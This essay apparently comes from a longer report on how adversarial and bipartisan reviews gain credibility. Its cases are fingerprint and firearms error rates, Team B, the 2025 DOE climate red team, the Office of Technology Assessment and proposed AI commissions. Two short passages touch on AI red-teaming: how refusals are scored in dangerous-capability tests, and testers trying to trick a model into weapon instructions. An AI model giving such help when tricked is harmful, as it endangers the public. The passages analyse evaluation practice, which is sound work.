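In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues, some of them at the FBI, published a study of 169 fingerprint examiners, each of whom compared about 100 pairs of prints. The examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of usable prints from different people, a rate of about 0.15%. They missed true matches much more often, at a rate of 7.5%. No two examiners made a false match on the same pair, so blind verification would probably have caught all six. This is good evidence for the inspector general's advice after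 the Mayfield case, although examiners who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. In a 2014 study for the Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, David Baldwin and colleagues sent cartridge cases to 218 examiners. When the cases came from different guns, examiners gave 22 false matches, 1,421 correct exclusions and 735 answers of "inconclusive". Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches, so the average rate of false matches is a poor guide to any particular examiner's accuracy.

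### What is an inconclusive answer?

The error rate in the Ames study depends almost entirely on how the scorer treats those 735 inconclusive answers:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Each choice can be defended. An inconclusive answer does not falsely accuse anyone, and some marks are too poor to support a conclusion, so an examiner who says so has arguably done the job correctly. This favours the 1.0% figure. PCAST left inconclusive answers out and used 1.5%, reasoning that a jury considering a claimed match needs to know how often definite conclusions are wrong. Critics reply that the cartridge cases did come from different guns, so an examiner who could not tell failed to clear someone who might be innocent.

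Scoring every "inconclusive" answer the same way can misrepresent an examiner's performance. If these answers count as acceptable, an examiner who gives no other answer gets a perfect score despite being useless. If they count as errors, the same examiner is scored as wrong every time, even if every sample was too damaged to compare. If they are left out, that examiner gets no score, and an examiner who uses the answer selectively can improve their score by avoiding hard comparisons.

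The pattern of answers in the Ames study suggests that poor samples were not the main reason for the inconclusive ones. Examiners were inconclusive on 34% of the pairs from different guns but only 1% of the pairs from the same gun. Some laboratories discourage examiners from excluding a gun based on fine marks alone, which could explain much of the difference. The difference also means that an inconclusive answer was evidence that the guns were different, though a juror might well hear it as "it could be the defendant's gun".

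Once the results are out, a prosecutor can quote an error rate of 1% by not counting inconclusive answers as errors, and a defence lawyer can quote 35% by counting them, both with correct arithmetic. Neither has much reason to give way. Before the test, they would still know which rule favoured them, because counting inconclusive answers as errors can only raise the rate. But they would not know whether there would be seven such answers or 735, and each would have more to gain from a rule that the other could not later reject. They could ask a neutral panel to decide beforehand which samples contain enough detail for a conclusion, and count an inconclusive answer as an error only on those. They would publish the rule before the test, as in any pre-registered test, and should publish the full counts afterwards so that anyone who disliked the rule could apply another.

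AI tests have inconclusive answers too. Suppose testers ask a model 200 times to help with a dangerous task. It gives useful help 20 times, tries and fails 120 times, and refuses 60 times. The developer could report a success rate of 10%. Leaving out the refusals raises it to 14%, and a critic who assumes the model could have done the task whenever it refused would say 40%. The right figure depends on the question. Refusals should count in the developer's favour if the test measures what help ordinary users will get, but not if it measures what a thief could do after stealing a copy and removing its safeguards. The developer and its critics need to agree which of these they are measuring before testing begins.

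## Opposing teams of experts: the 1976 Soviet estimate and the 2025 climate report

Opponents can sometimes agree on how to score a test because neither knows the result yet. Red and blue teams, however, usually argue over an existing finding that the red team wants to overturn. The names come from war games, in which the red team plays the enemy.

Such a contest could add credibility as well as expose errors, because doubters can see someone making their case. But to be fair it needs several things:

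- Both teams see the same evidence. Otherwise each can blame the disagreement on something the other has not seen.
- The organisers fix the question beforehand, so that a team that is losing cannot switch to another one.
- Each team can answer the other's criticisms before anyone announces a result.
- A judge whom both teams accept decides which criticisms succeed and when the exercise is over.

### Team B

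In the 1970s the US intelligence agencies wrote a regular National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, which could affect tens of billions of dollars of defence spending. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter of the University of Chicago accused the CIA of consistently underestimating future Soviet missile numbers. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes a 1993 article from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that traces the 1976 Team B exercise to this accusation.

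The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, also thought the estimates were too low. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the board proposed a "competitive analysis" in August 1975. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded it to examine one of the estimates first. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

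Three panels of outside experts, together called Team B, received the same intelligence as the agencies' analysts, who became Team A. One panel studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, one studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and one studied Soviet strategic aims. Members of the advisory board, which had already decided that the estimates were too low, actively helped choose the experts.

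Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet aims. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, and Paul Wolfowitz. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, Pipes later said he chose Wolfowitz because Richard Perle, a Senate aide, "recommended him so highly". The Bulletin article describes the panel's members as "all hard-liners".

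The Senate committee found that the two technical panels had clearly made a constructive contribution, and that they and the agencies' analysts had listened to each other. The panel on Soviet aims had much less of this exchange with the analysts. It spent a lot of its time criticising estimates from earlier years, although the organisers had agreed that it would produce alternatives to the 1976 estimate. The agencies made the contest more uneven by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents.

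The subject of the dispute probably mattered as much as the people involved. Two engineers who disagree about a missile's accuracy can go through the same test data and find where their reasoning differs, but they can't learn from test data what a government intends to do with the missile.

### A question that invites one answer

According to the part of its report reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), the panel had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimate concluded. Able people can nearly always make a good case for something they already believe.

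Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimate said. A panel of hard-liners might report a good case for that view 95% of the time if it was true and 80% of the time if it was false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, so the report raises the reader's belief only to 34%. If the same panel had reported that there was no good case, the ratio would have been 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, and the reader's belief would have fallen to 10%. A one-sided panel can therefore provide strong evidence, but mainly when it reaches a conclusion that the people who appointed it did not want.

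Cold War historian Raymond Garthoff made the same point. He wrote that, given the panel's ominous assumptions, it was "not surprising that it came up with more ominous findings" (quoted in Powerbase's *Team B*).

### Leaks and a divided Senate committee

The exercise was secret, but details leaked to the press several times. One article in December 1976 said that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", which the Senate committee called incorrect. Team A could not defend its estimate in public because it was classified. Militarist Monitor alleges that the leaks were an attempt to damage Jimmy Carter in that year's presidential election, but the committee could not establish who was responsible.

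In February 1978 the committee concluded that outside review of the estimates was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, but that the choice of members for the panel on Soviet aims had "predetermined" its outcome. It recommended more outside reviews, by groups with a wider range of views. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a 2004 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, goes further and blames the whole idea for damaging the work of intelligence professionals. That seems too harsh, given how well the technical panels did.

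Three senators added their own views, which did not divide neatly by party. Gary Hart, a Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, defended it. He argued that it made sense to appoint people who had disagreed with earlier estimates if the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. He also warned that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call its members biased.

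Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that the committee had declined to say which team was right. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can judge its quality while ignoring its substance. This is a strong objection, though in 1978 the committee had no reliable way to learn what Soviet leaders intended. Nobody judged between the teams during the exercise, and the only official body that reviewed it afterwards ruled only on procedure.

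### What later evidence showed

Team B's defenders were right that estimates in the 1960s understated the Soviet missile buildup. According to Wallop, the estimates first said that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American number of missiles, then that it would not greatly exceed that number, and both predictions were wrong. He and Moynihan argued that the analysts erred by assuming Soviet planners thought like American ones. American policy relied on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if the other can still destroy it in return, but Soviet military writers discussed how to fight and win a nuclear war.

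Some later evidence supports this reading. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes a historian's view that Russian sources show the team was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues", despite mistakes of its own. But former Soviet officers and officials interviewed by an American defence contractor around the end of the Cold War described leaders who prepared to fight a nuclear war and were also terrified of one. The contractor concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred.

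Team B judged Soviet weapons badly. It predicted more than twice as many Backfire bombers by 1984 as the Soviet Union built. It found no evidence of a working Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agencies' own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how quickly Soviet nuclear forces would modernise, even though Team B's supporters were complaining during those years that the official estimates were too low.

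Even the well-run panel on missile accuracy may have pushed the agencies in the wrong direction. The panel argued that Soviet missiles could be more accurate than the estimate allowed, but in the mid-1980s the CIA concluded that it had been overrating the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the most important Soviet missiles.

Team B was much more successful politically. Moynihan wrote in 1978 that its view of the Soviet build-up had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in about a year, and he cited a Democratic defence secretary and a Democratic congressman who now shared the worry. The build-up, rather than Team B, may have persuaded them. But if the exercise helped, it made a partly mistaken finding more credible. Its reputation among scholars declined. Pulcini writes in *Breaking the ONE* that contemporaries and later scholars have generally interpreted the episode in line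 with the team's hard-line membership.

### Half a red team exercise on climate

In April 2017 Steven Koonin, a physicist who had worked in President Obama's Energy Department, proposed a similar contest for climate science. A red team would criticise a major climate assessment, a blue team would reply, and the two would continue in public until they had little to add. A commission would moderate the exchange and hold hearings on the remaining disagreements. Scott Pruitt, who then ran the EPA, liked the idea and talked of putting the debate on television. Many climate scientists objected that peer review already tested their work, and that two teams of equal size would make a small minority look like half the field. White House officials stopped the plan before it began.

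In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright commissioned a red team but left out the rest of Koonin's design. Its five members were Koonin, the atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the climatologist Judith Curry and the economist Ross McKitrick. The department published their report in July. In *Some Thoughts on Our DOE Report*, Spencer (2025) wrote, "We are the 'Red Team'," and added that the blue team had been having its say since the late 1980s.

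Spencer accepted that carbon dioxide had probably caused most of the recent warming. But he wrote that the report presented evidence that warming had been weaker than expected and had so far done more good than harm, that no long-term change in severe weather could be tied to emissions, and that climate models were not fit to guide energy policy.

The authors thought official assessments had left such evidence out. Spencer argued that governments fund research into problems and not into "non-problems", so thousands of careers, including his own, depended on climate change being a threat. He also said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had stopped inviting sceptics to lead its chapters. In a foreword reproduced in Climate Etc.'s *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE* (2025), Wright called the authors a diverse team of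 independent experts and invited public comment. Spencer's argument about incentives is a fair reason to check the mainstream assessments, but it can't show that they are wrong.

### The scientists' reply

More than 85 scientists wrote a joint response of about 450 pages. DeSmog's *Scores of Climate Experts Condemn Trump Climate Report as ‘Junk Science’* quotes their complaint of "pervasive problems with misrepresentation and selective citation of the scientific literature". The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, concluded in a separate 135-page assessment that the evidence linking emissions to public harm had become stronger since 2009.

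In the dispute over severe weather, a neutral judge could have helped a lot by quickly pointing out that the two sides were citing IPCC findings on different questions. A reader of Spencer's blog challenged his claim with a passage from the IPCC's chapter on extremes, which calls it an "established fact" that emissions have made some extremes more frequent or more intense. Spencer replied that his claim came from the IPCC too. He was relying on an IPCC table of changes that are already large compared with ordinary variation from year to year. If a region's heaviest rainfall typically varies by 20% and has increased by 10%, the increase may be real but still too small to qualify for the table.

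A similar problem arose in a debate at the University of Texas in February 2026, where Christy, Koonin and McKitrick faced a single critic, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler. Koonin argued that the models did not match observed temperatures. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Koonin's Continuing Calumnies*, replied that the same model gives different results when it starts from slightly different weather, so scientists should reject a model only if observed temperatures fall outside the full range of its results. Koonin said this made the uncertainty so wide that it was "almost essentially useless".

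Schmidt unfairly called that remark an admission of scientific misconduct. Koonin has a point that passing an easy test is not very impressive. But he can't count a model as a failure just because a fair test is weak, and by Schmidt's calculation the test does reject the five models that predict the most warming. The two sides should have agreed on a rule for rejecting a model before they compared temperatures.

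### The authors answer their critics

The authors had promised to respond to serious comments and correct mistakes. Spencer soon acknowledged a terminology error about the oceans. In Climate Etc.'s *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025), Curry said that several of the comments Carbon Brief had collected from 56 scientists were useful for a revision. But in a less reassuring email from June 2025, before the report came out, Spencer wrote that it was "nice that we have a blanket response already written" for people who disliked the group's interpretation. A court later made the email public, and the Environmental Defense Fund published it. He was probably joking, since the response came from the official National Climate Assessment's replies to its own critics.

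The fullest defence was McKitrick's *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* (2026). He said the group had not been secretive, since the IPCC also writes its drafts in private, whereas his group had expected the department to publish every comment. He said it was not attacking climate science, since it quoted the IPCC at length. He also said it had demanded and received complete editorial independence and had no contact with the officials who were reconsidering climate regulation.

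His comparison with the IPCC is partly fair, but it leaves out the choice of authors. The group included nobody who held the mainstream view and could object during the writing. The department told Nature that it had reviewed the report internally and was now opening it to wider peer review, but the government was already using the report by then.

### A law about balance

In August 2025 two environmental groups, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. This law requires committees of outsiders that advise the US government to hold open meetings, keep public records and have a fair balance of views. The groups' complaint alleged that Wright had chosen all five authors for their scepticism.

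McKitrick replies that the law covers advice on policy, which the group was not asked to give and did not give. But E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that by December the government's lawyer had said "We are not contesting the merits" of the claim against the Energy Department. On January 30, 2026, Judge William Young, a Reagan nominee, declared that the group had been subject to the law. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, he found that it had broken the rules on open meetings, records and balance.

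The judge did not rule on the science. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken this law (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*). That gives some support to McKitrick's account of the group's independence. However, a lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund told New York Times reporter Lisa Friedman that the emails showed political appointees passing instructions to the authors.

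The Energy Department had disbanded the group in September 2025. McKitrick says court-imposed conditions prevent the five from answering comments together or publishing a revised report. On November 12, Dessler wrote in *The Fix is Still In* (2026) that one of the authors had told him a revision now exists. He argued that it will have little value unless a neutral editor decides whether the authors have dealt with each criticism, as an editor at a scientific journal would. Dessler calls the report "fossil-fuel propaganda", so he could not be that editor, but his argument applies to any red team, whose members should not decide alone which criticisms of their report are valid.

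Given this ruling, an American agency would probably break the same law if it appointed a group of only outside sceptics, or only outside alarmists, to attack an AI risk assessment.

### Repeal without the report

The EPA had used the report to justify repealing its 2009 endangerment finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and became the basis for regulating them. The agency formally proposed the repeal on August 1, 2025, three days after the report came out. It argued, among other things, that the science was too uncertain.

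The final repeal in February 2026 dropped that argument. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the repeal relied instead on legal claims, for example that "air pollution" in the Clean Air Act means pollution with local or regional effects. In a footnote quoted in Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, the EPA says that it does not rely on the report for any part of the repeal because of concerns raised by some commenters. McKitrick says the EPA was not rejecting the report, because an agency without authority over greenhouse gases cannot rule on climate science either way. His explanation is consistent with the EPA's legal position, but it doesn't explain why the footnote mentions the commenters.

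The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* argues that the final rule still depends on disputing the science, though the EPA presents the rule as legal interpretation. One example is the EPA's claim that regulating vehicles would be futile because it would hardly affect global temperature. States, cities and environmental groups are challenging the repeal in a federal appeals court. In July 2026 many of them asked the court to pause the case, complaining that the EPA had replaced the climate report with a new futility analysis whose methods it had not disclosed before. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, calls this reason trivial in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* and accuses the challengers of stalling. As of mid-August the court had not set a schedule for the main arguments.

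The EPA also plans to repeal the carbon limits on power plants. Chemnick (2026) reported in August that the repeal had been pending at the White House since May (*A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*).

The report did find some supporters. *Florida DOGE embraces Trump's disputed climate report* (Aton and Waldman, 2026) describes how Florida's Republican administration cited it to question the "so-called climate crisis" while trying to limit local spending. But the report changed few minds among the scientists it was meant to challenge, and the agency that had the most use for it decided it was safer not to rely on it.

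### A critic who checked for himself

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the standard records of global temperature, partly because many weather stations were badly placed or stood in growing cities, which are warmer than the countryside. In 2010 he helped to start Berkeley Earth, which rebuilt the land record from several times as many stations. Its funders included a foundation linked to Charles Koch, an oil billionaire whose money had supported climate sceptics.

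In 2011 the group reported that the land had warmed about as much as the older records showed, and that neither poor-quality weather stations nor urban heat explained the warming. The next year Muller wrote that humans were almost entirely responsible for it. By the calculation described earlier, this was strong evidence, because his funding and his previous doubts had given readers reason to expect a different answer.

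Many sceptics still rejected the project's findings. Anthony Watts, who ran the popular sceptical blog Watts Up With That?, had said he would accept whatever the project found, but when the results came out he objected to the methods and to their release before peer review. Curry, who had been a member of the team, publicly criticised how Muller presented the findings. A critic who changes sides can also lose the standing that made the change persuasive. Others said that Muller had never been a real sceptic, and he had indeed accepted for years that carbon dioxide was probably warming the planet.

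Berkeley Earth did settle the narrower question of whether the thermometers are right. Its temperature record is now one of the standard ones, and serious sceptics argue much more about the causes and effects of warming than about the measurements. Like Team B's technical panels, it succeeded on a question with a measurable answer.

### Who picks, who judges, and when it ends

Neither Team B nor the 2025 report is good evidence that pairing opponents adds credibility, but neither tested the idea fairly, because in both cases officials who already doubted the finding chose the red team. The climate exercise also had no official blue team, so the other side had to organise itself after the report was published.

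Letting each side name its own team would answer part of Moynihan's warning, because neither could then say that its opponents had picked weak experts to represent it. It would be harder to find a judge whom both sides trust. They might accept the same statistician on a narrow question, such as whether a test of an AI model could miss a hidden ability, but almost everyone qualified to judge whether advanced AI will seek power has already taken a side. The organisers could break such a broad question into smaller ones and state openly which parts remain undecided.

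They should also decide in advance when to stop. A company or government that wants to avoid a rule can cite a continuing debate as a reason to wait, even if it never wins the argument. Defenders of an official finding are tempted to end the debate before anyone has examined their weakest point. A fixed number of replies, followed by a joint list of what the teams agree on and what they still dispute, would limit both problems.

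### Red-teaming a model is something else

AI companies use "red-teaming" for a different activity, in which testers search for failures in a model. They might try to trick it into explaining how to make a weapon. If they succeed, anyone with access to the model can repeat the attack, so the testers' politics hardly matter.

A failed search is harder to interpret. If one attempt in 1,000 would expose a weakness, a team that makes 500 independent attempts has a 61% chance of missing it. The developer may then report that experts red-teamed the model and found nothing serious. A red team for the risk assessment would ask how many attempts the experts made, how skilled they were, and whether the developer's conclusion follows.

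## Panels balanced by party: the Office of Technology Assessment and proposals for an AI commission

Officials who already doubted the findings under review chose the experts for both Team B and the 2025 climate report. A bipartisan review panel gives the two parties equal control over who is chosen. The US Congress tried this for two decades at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency it created in 1972 to study the effects of new technology.

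Congress wanted its own experts because most of its technical advice came from people who stood to gain from its decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. Members of Congress have much the same problem when they depend on AI companies to explain the risks of AI.

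### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with three members from each party in each chamber. A majority required seven votes, so neither party could win a vote alone. The board appointed and could dismiss the director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate.

*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984) describes a typical study. The staff recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists and representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times to criticise the work, and up to 100 outsiders might review a draft. The director then sent the board the final version with a memo listing the main criticisms and the office's replies, and the board decided whether to release it. A full report took one to two years and cost about $500,000.

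The office took sole responsibility for its reports, so panel members did not have to endorse them, and the office could include a danger that some members disputed. The reports also set out policy options without recommending one, so a legislator could accept the facts without committing to a policy.

### A paper on space lasers

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. The office commissioned a study from Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) examined lasers and other beam weapons and judged the prospect of a successful defence based on them "so remote that it should not serve as the basis" of public expectations or policy. Senators Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, and Larry Pressler,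 a Republican, had jointly asked the office to publish the work.

SDI's supporters were furious. Warner, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed out that Carter's study was a "background paper", which did not need the board's approval. It had cost $29,700, $300 under the limit for spending without the board's approval. Pressler released it the day after the office sent it to board members. The office's most controversial publication had therefore come out without approval from the board, which was what made the office bipartisan.

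The Defense Department asked the office to withdraw the paper, saying it had many errors. The director, John Gibbons, asked three experts to review it: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and the former defence official William Perry. All three supported the paper. Warner dismissed them as unsympathetic to missile defence, though he gave evidence only for Townes. But Gibbons had picked all three, and their verdict would have been harder to dismiss if he had let the Pentagon name one.

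Some critics also accused Carter of revealing secrets. He had a high security clearance and had visited a nuclear weapons laboratory. He and his programme manager had shown the draft informally to an Army official but had not obtained formal clearance to publish it. The Pentagon was reluctant to ask for an FBI investigation, partly because it would have had to publicly identify the sensitive passages. An AI company that accused an outside tester of publishing dangerous details would face the same difficulty.

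Warner still thought the office's usual quality controls were as careful as those of similar agencies. He wanted the board to approve every publication, and wanted reports to include comments from the agency under review and dissents from panel members. These were good suggestions. He also wanted to let advisory panels veto reports they considered biased, which could have allowed a panel to block a correct but unwelcome finding.

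### Could anyone trust the software?

In December 1985, Congress passed a law ordering the office to study whether SDI was feasible and could survive an attack, and asking specifically about its software. The system would have to detect missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets. It would have only four or five minutes to hit the missiles while their engines were still burning.

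The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) lists an advisory panel with members on both sides of the SDI debate. The panel included executives from two large defence contractors, Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, and a Los Alamos scientist who became the SDI programme's chief scientist. It also included David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from a Pentagon panel because he thought nobody could make SDI's software trustworthy. The balance did not extend to the project's director, Thomas Karas, who according to Warner had already written a book concluding that space lasers would not protect Americans from nuclear war.

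The report found a "significant probability", defined as one large enough to take seriously, that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real war. A catastrophic failure meant a performance loss of at least 90%. The reasoning was that other large software systems, such as the long-distance telephone network, had become dependable only after years of use and repair. A missile defence would not have those years of use, because it would probably be used in war only once.

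The report printed the SDI programme's reply directly after this finding, which let readers compare the two positions. SDI officials said the problems were manageable and adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship defences without testing the complete systems. The report also gave Congress five options, from planning for early deployment to returning to a smaller research programme.

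Congress received the classified report in August 1987, but secrecy delayed the public version until May 1988. The Defense Department withheld the final three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat or attack the system. The office objected that this stifled public debate and concealed nothing an enemy didn't already know. It published the chapters' tables of contents and main conclusions, so readers at least knew what was missing. An AI assessor who has to withhold details of a weapons test could do the same.

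### "Significant" is not "likely"

Newspapers reported the findings in late April 1988. In the Los Angeles Times, *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system would "likely" fail catastrophically, and the paper's editorial *Catastrophic Failure* gave this "a very good chance". Gibbons and the head of the SDI programme, General James Abrahamson, then wrote a joint letter to the Washington Post explaining that "significant probability" did not mean "likely".

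SDI's supporters exaggerated in the other direction. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), a Heritage Foundation paper by Kim Holmes, quoted the joint letter and concluded that the chance of failure was "remote". The office had actually said the chance was large enough to take seriously.

The office could have prevented some of this by giving a rough range for the probability of catastrophic failure. Suppose a working system would stop 30% of Soviet warheads, the minimum that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted from its first phase, and a catastrophic failure would reduce this to 3%. The system would stop an average of 29.7% of warheads if the probability of failure was 1%, but about 14% if it was 60%. Readers could interpret the office's wording as either probability and form very different opinions of the programme.

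The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) gave a better technical reply a year later. It conceded that the office had not said SDI would fail, but argued that critics wrongly assumed one huge program would run the whole defence. Thousands of small interceptors could each carry their own computer, so one failure would not disable the rest. A Pentagon study group had estimated that such a system would need only 20% more weapons without coordination than with perfect coordination. Leaving out coordination would make the software simpler. But identical interceptors would probably run copies of the same program, so a single error could still disable many of them. Simulated attacks would also reveal only the problems that someone had thought to simulate.

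The United States never built the system, so nobody knows how its software would have performed in a war. The finding's credibility was mixed. Abrahamson accepted the office's wording enough to sign a letter explaining it, but Senator Jesse Helms called its work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". In *‘Catastrophic Failure’*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, a reader dismissed the finding as the work of "an arm of the Democratic Congress". Six of the office's twelve board members were Republicans, as the letterhead of *Letter to William H. Webster from John H. Gibbons* (1988) confirms, but that balance couldn't reassure people who didn't know the board existed.

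### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994, having promised to shrink the government. The next year Congress stopped funding the office, officially to save money and avoid duplication. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that Senate Republican leaders thought another agency, the Congressional Research Service, could take over many of the office's duties. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, praised the office's "invaluable service" but argued that others could do the same work.

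The office's 1995 budget was only $21.3 million, or about $14 of every $1 million that the federal government spent. But closing it had symbolic value, because it showed that Congress would cut its own staff before cutting other people's. R Street Institute's *Fact Sheet* quotes the Heritage Foundation as saying at the time that the office did "good work and useful work", but that closing it would make eliminating other government functions "far easier".

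Perceived bias is another explanation. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. Some on the left called the office a rubber stamp for the White House. The Republican complaint had a structural basis, because committee chairs could request studies and they came from the majority party. Democrats controlled the House from the office's creation until 1995, so an evenly split board oversaw an agenda that one party had more power to set. Giving each party an equal number of requests would have fixed this imbalance.

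The office was also slow. Robert Walker, a Republican former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. The public version of the SDI report came out 29 months after the law that ordered it, though negotiations over secrets took about eight of those months. The delay did little harm, because the government did not plan to decide on deployment until the early 1990s. An equally slow report on an AI model would probably appear after the developer had replaced the model.

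The drive to cut spending best explains why the office closed in 1995 rather than earlier. It had too few Republican defenders, probably because members suspected it of bias and many never used its slow reports. One defender was Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, who proposed moving most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service with about a third less money. The conservative Henry Hyde supported him, but the plan failed. Suspicion of bias may matter more to the office's possible revival than it did to its closure, since the Congressional Research Service cites a 2004 article that called bias the main reason Republicans opposed bringing it back.

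Moran (2026) gives a simpler explanation in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, which is that conservatives closed the office because its independence infuriated them. He wants Congress to rebuild it for AI, but he calls its closure a win for "ignorance, bias, and deference to private industry". That language is unlikely to attract the Republican votes that a lasting revival would need.

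### What replaced it

At first, Congress turned more often to the National Academies, whose committees usually agree on recommendations, but the increase didn't last. Since 2002 it has relied increasingly on its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office. The agency produced 16 technology assessments by 2019, then opened a science office with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. It has a reputation for independence, but it doesn't have a board split between the parties to approve its reports.

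Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the Office of Technology Assessment by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The law's ban on operating laboratories or test facilities would hamper work on AI, because the office could hire outside testers but could not build the equipment to test models itself.

### How the 9/11 Commission reached unanimity

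The 9/11 Commission is the usual example of a bipartisan panel that worked. Its five Republicans and five Democrats published a unanimous report in July 2004, and Congress adopted many of its recommendations that December, including the creation of a director of national intelligence.

President Bush chose the chairman, Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor. Democratic leaders in Congress chose the vice chairman, the former congressman Lee Hamilton, and congressional leaders of both parties appointed the other members. None of the ten could be a serving government official. The commission could issue a subpoena only if Kean and Hamilton agreed or six members voted for it, so neither party could issue one alone. Kean and Hamilton hired a single staff instead of one for each party and often appeared in public together. Victims' families also pressured the White House, which had first opposed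 the commission and then resisted some of its document requests.

The subject also helped, because everyone agreed that the attacks had happened and the commissioners could settle many disputes by checking records or questioning witnesses. An AI commission would have to judge the probability of disasters that have not happened, which is closer to Team B's task of judging Soviet intentions.

Unanimity also limited the report. The commissioners chose not to assign individual blame, which avoided an argument over whether Bill Clinton or George W. Bush had done more to ignore the threat. They also disagreed over how far American support for Israel had motivated al-Qaeda, and settled on cautious wording. Ernest May, a historian who helped write the report, later argued that the need for agreement had made it too indulgent towards both presidents and their advisers. The report was highly credible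 on what had happened, but it left open the question of who was at fault.

### Proposals for AI in 2026

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to President Biden's commerce secretary, cites the 9/11 Commission as a model for an AI commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). She wants the commission to be bipartisan and to make its first report within six months. Its members would include congressional committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. It would consider what the government should do, what developers should be responsible for, who should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent.

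All four are mainly questions of policy. Baird thinks the companies' own warnings should already have ended the debate over whether the government needs to act, but many of the people a bipartisan commission has to persuade disagree. She also proposes a timetable of six months, while the 9/11 Commission took 20. Her precedent is a private task force she helped run after the 9/11 attacks, which did not need the agreement of two parties' appointees. Unlike the 9/11 Commission, hers would include serving politicians and companies whose products it might recommend regulating.

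The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, proposes a committee of legislators from both chambers. Its article *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) gives the danger of AI systems automating AI research as the reason. Party leaders normally appoint the members of such committees. Equal numbers from each party do not guarantee a result. In 2011, a joint select committee of six Republicans and six Democrats failed to agree on how to reduce the federal deficit.

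Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, also wants a joint committee. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that she wants to model it on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, founded in 1946. That committee had real power over legislation, but critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear industry. Newsweek also reports that Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Republican Nathaniel Moran. A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators that can build support for a bill but cannot force a company to open its models to inspection.

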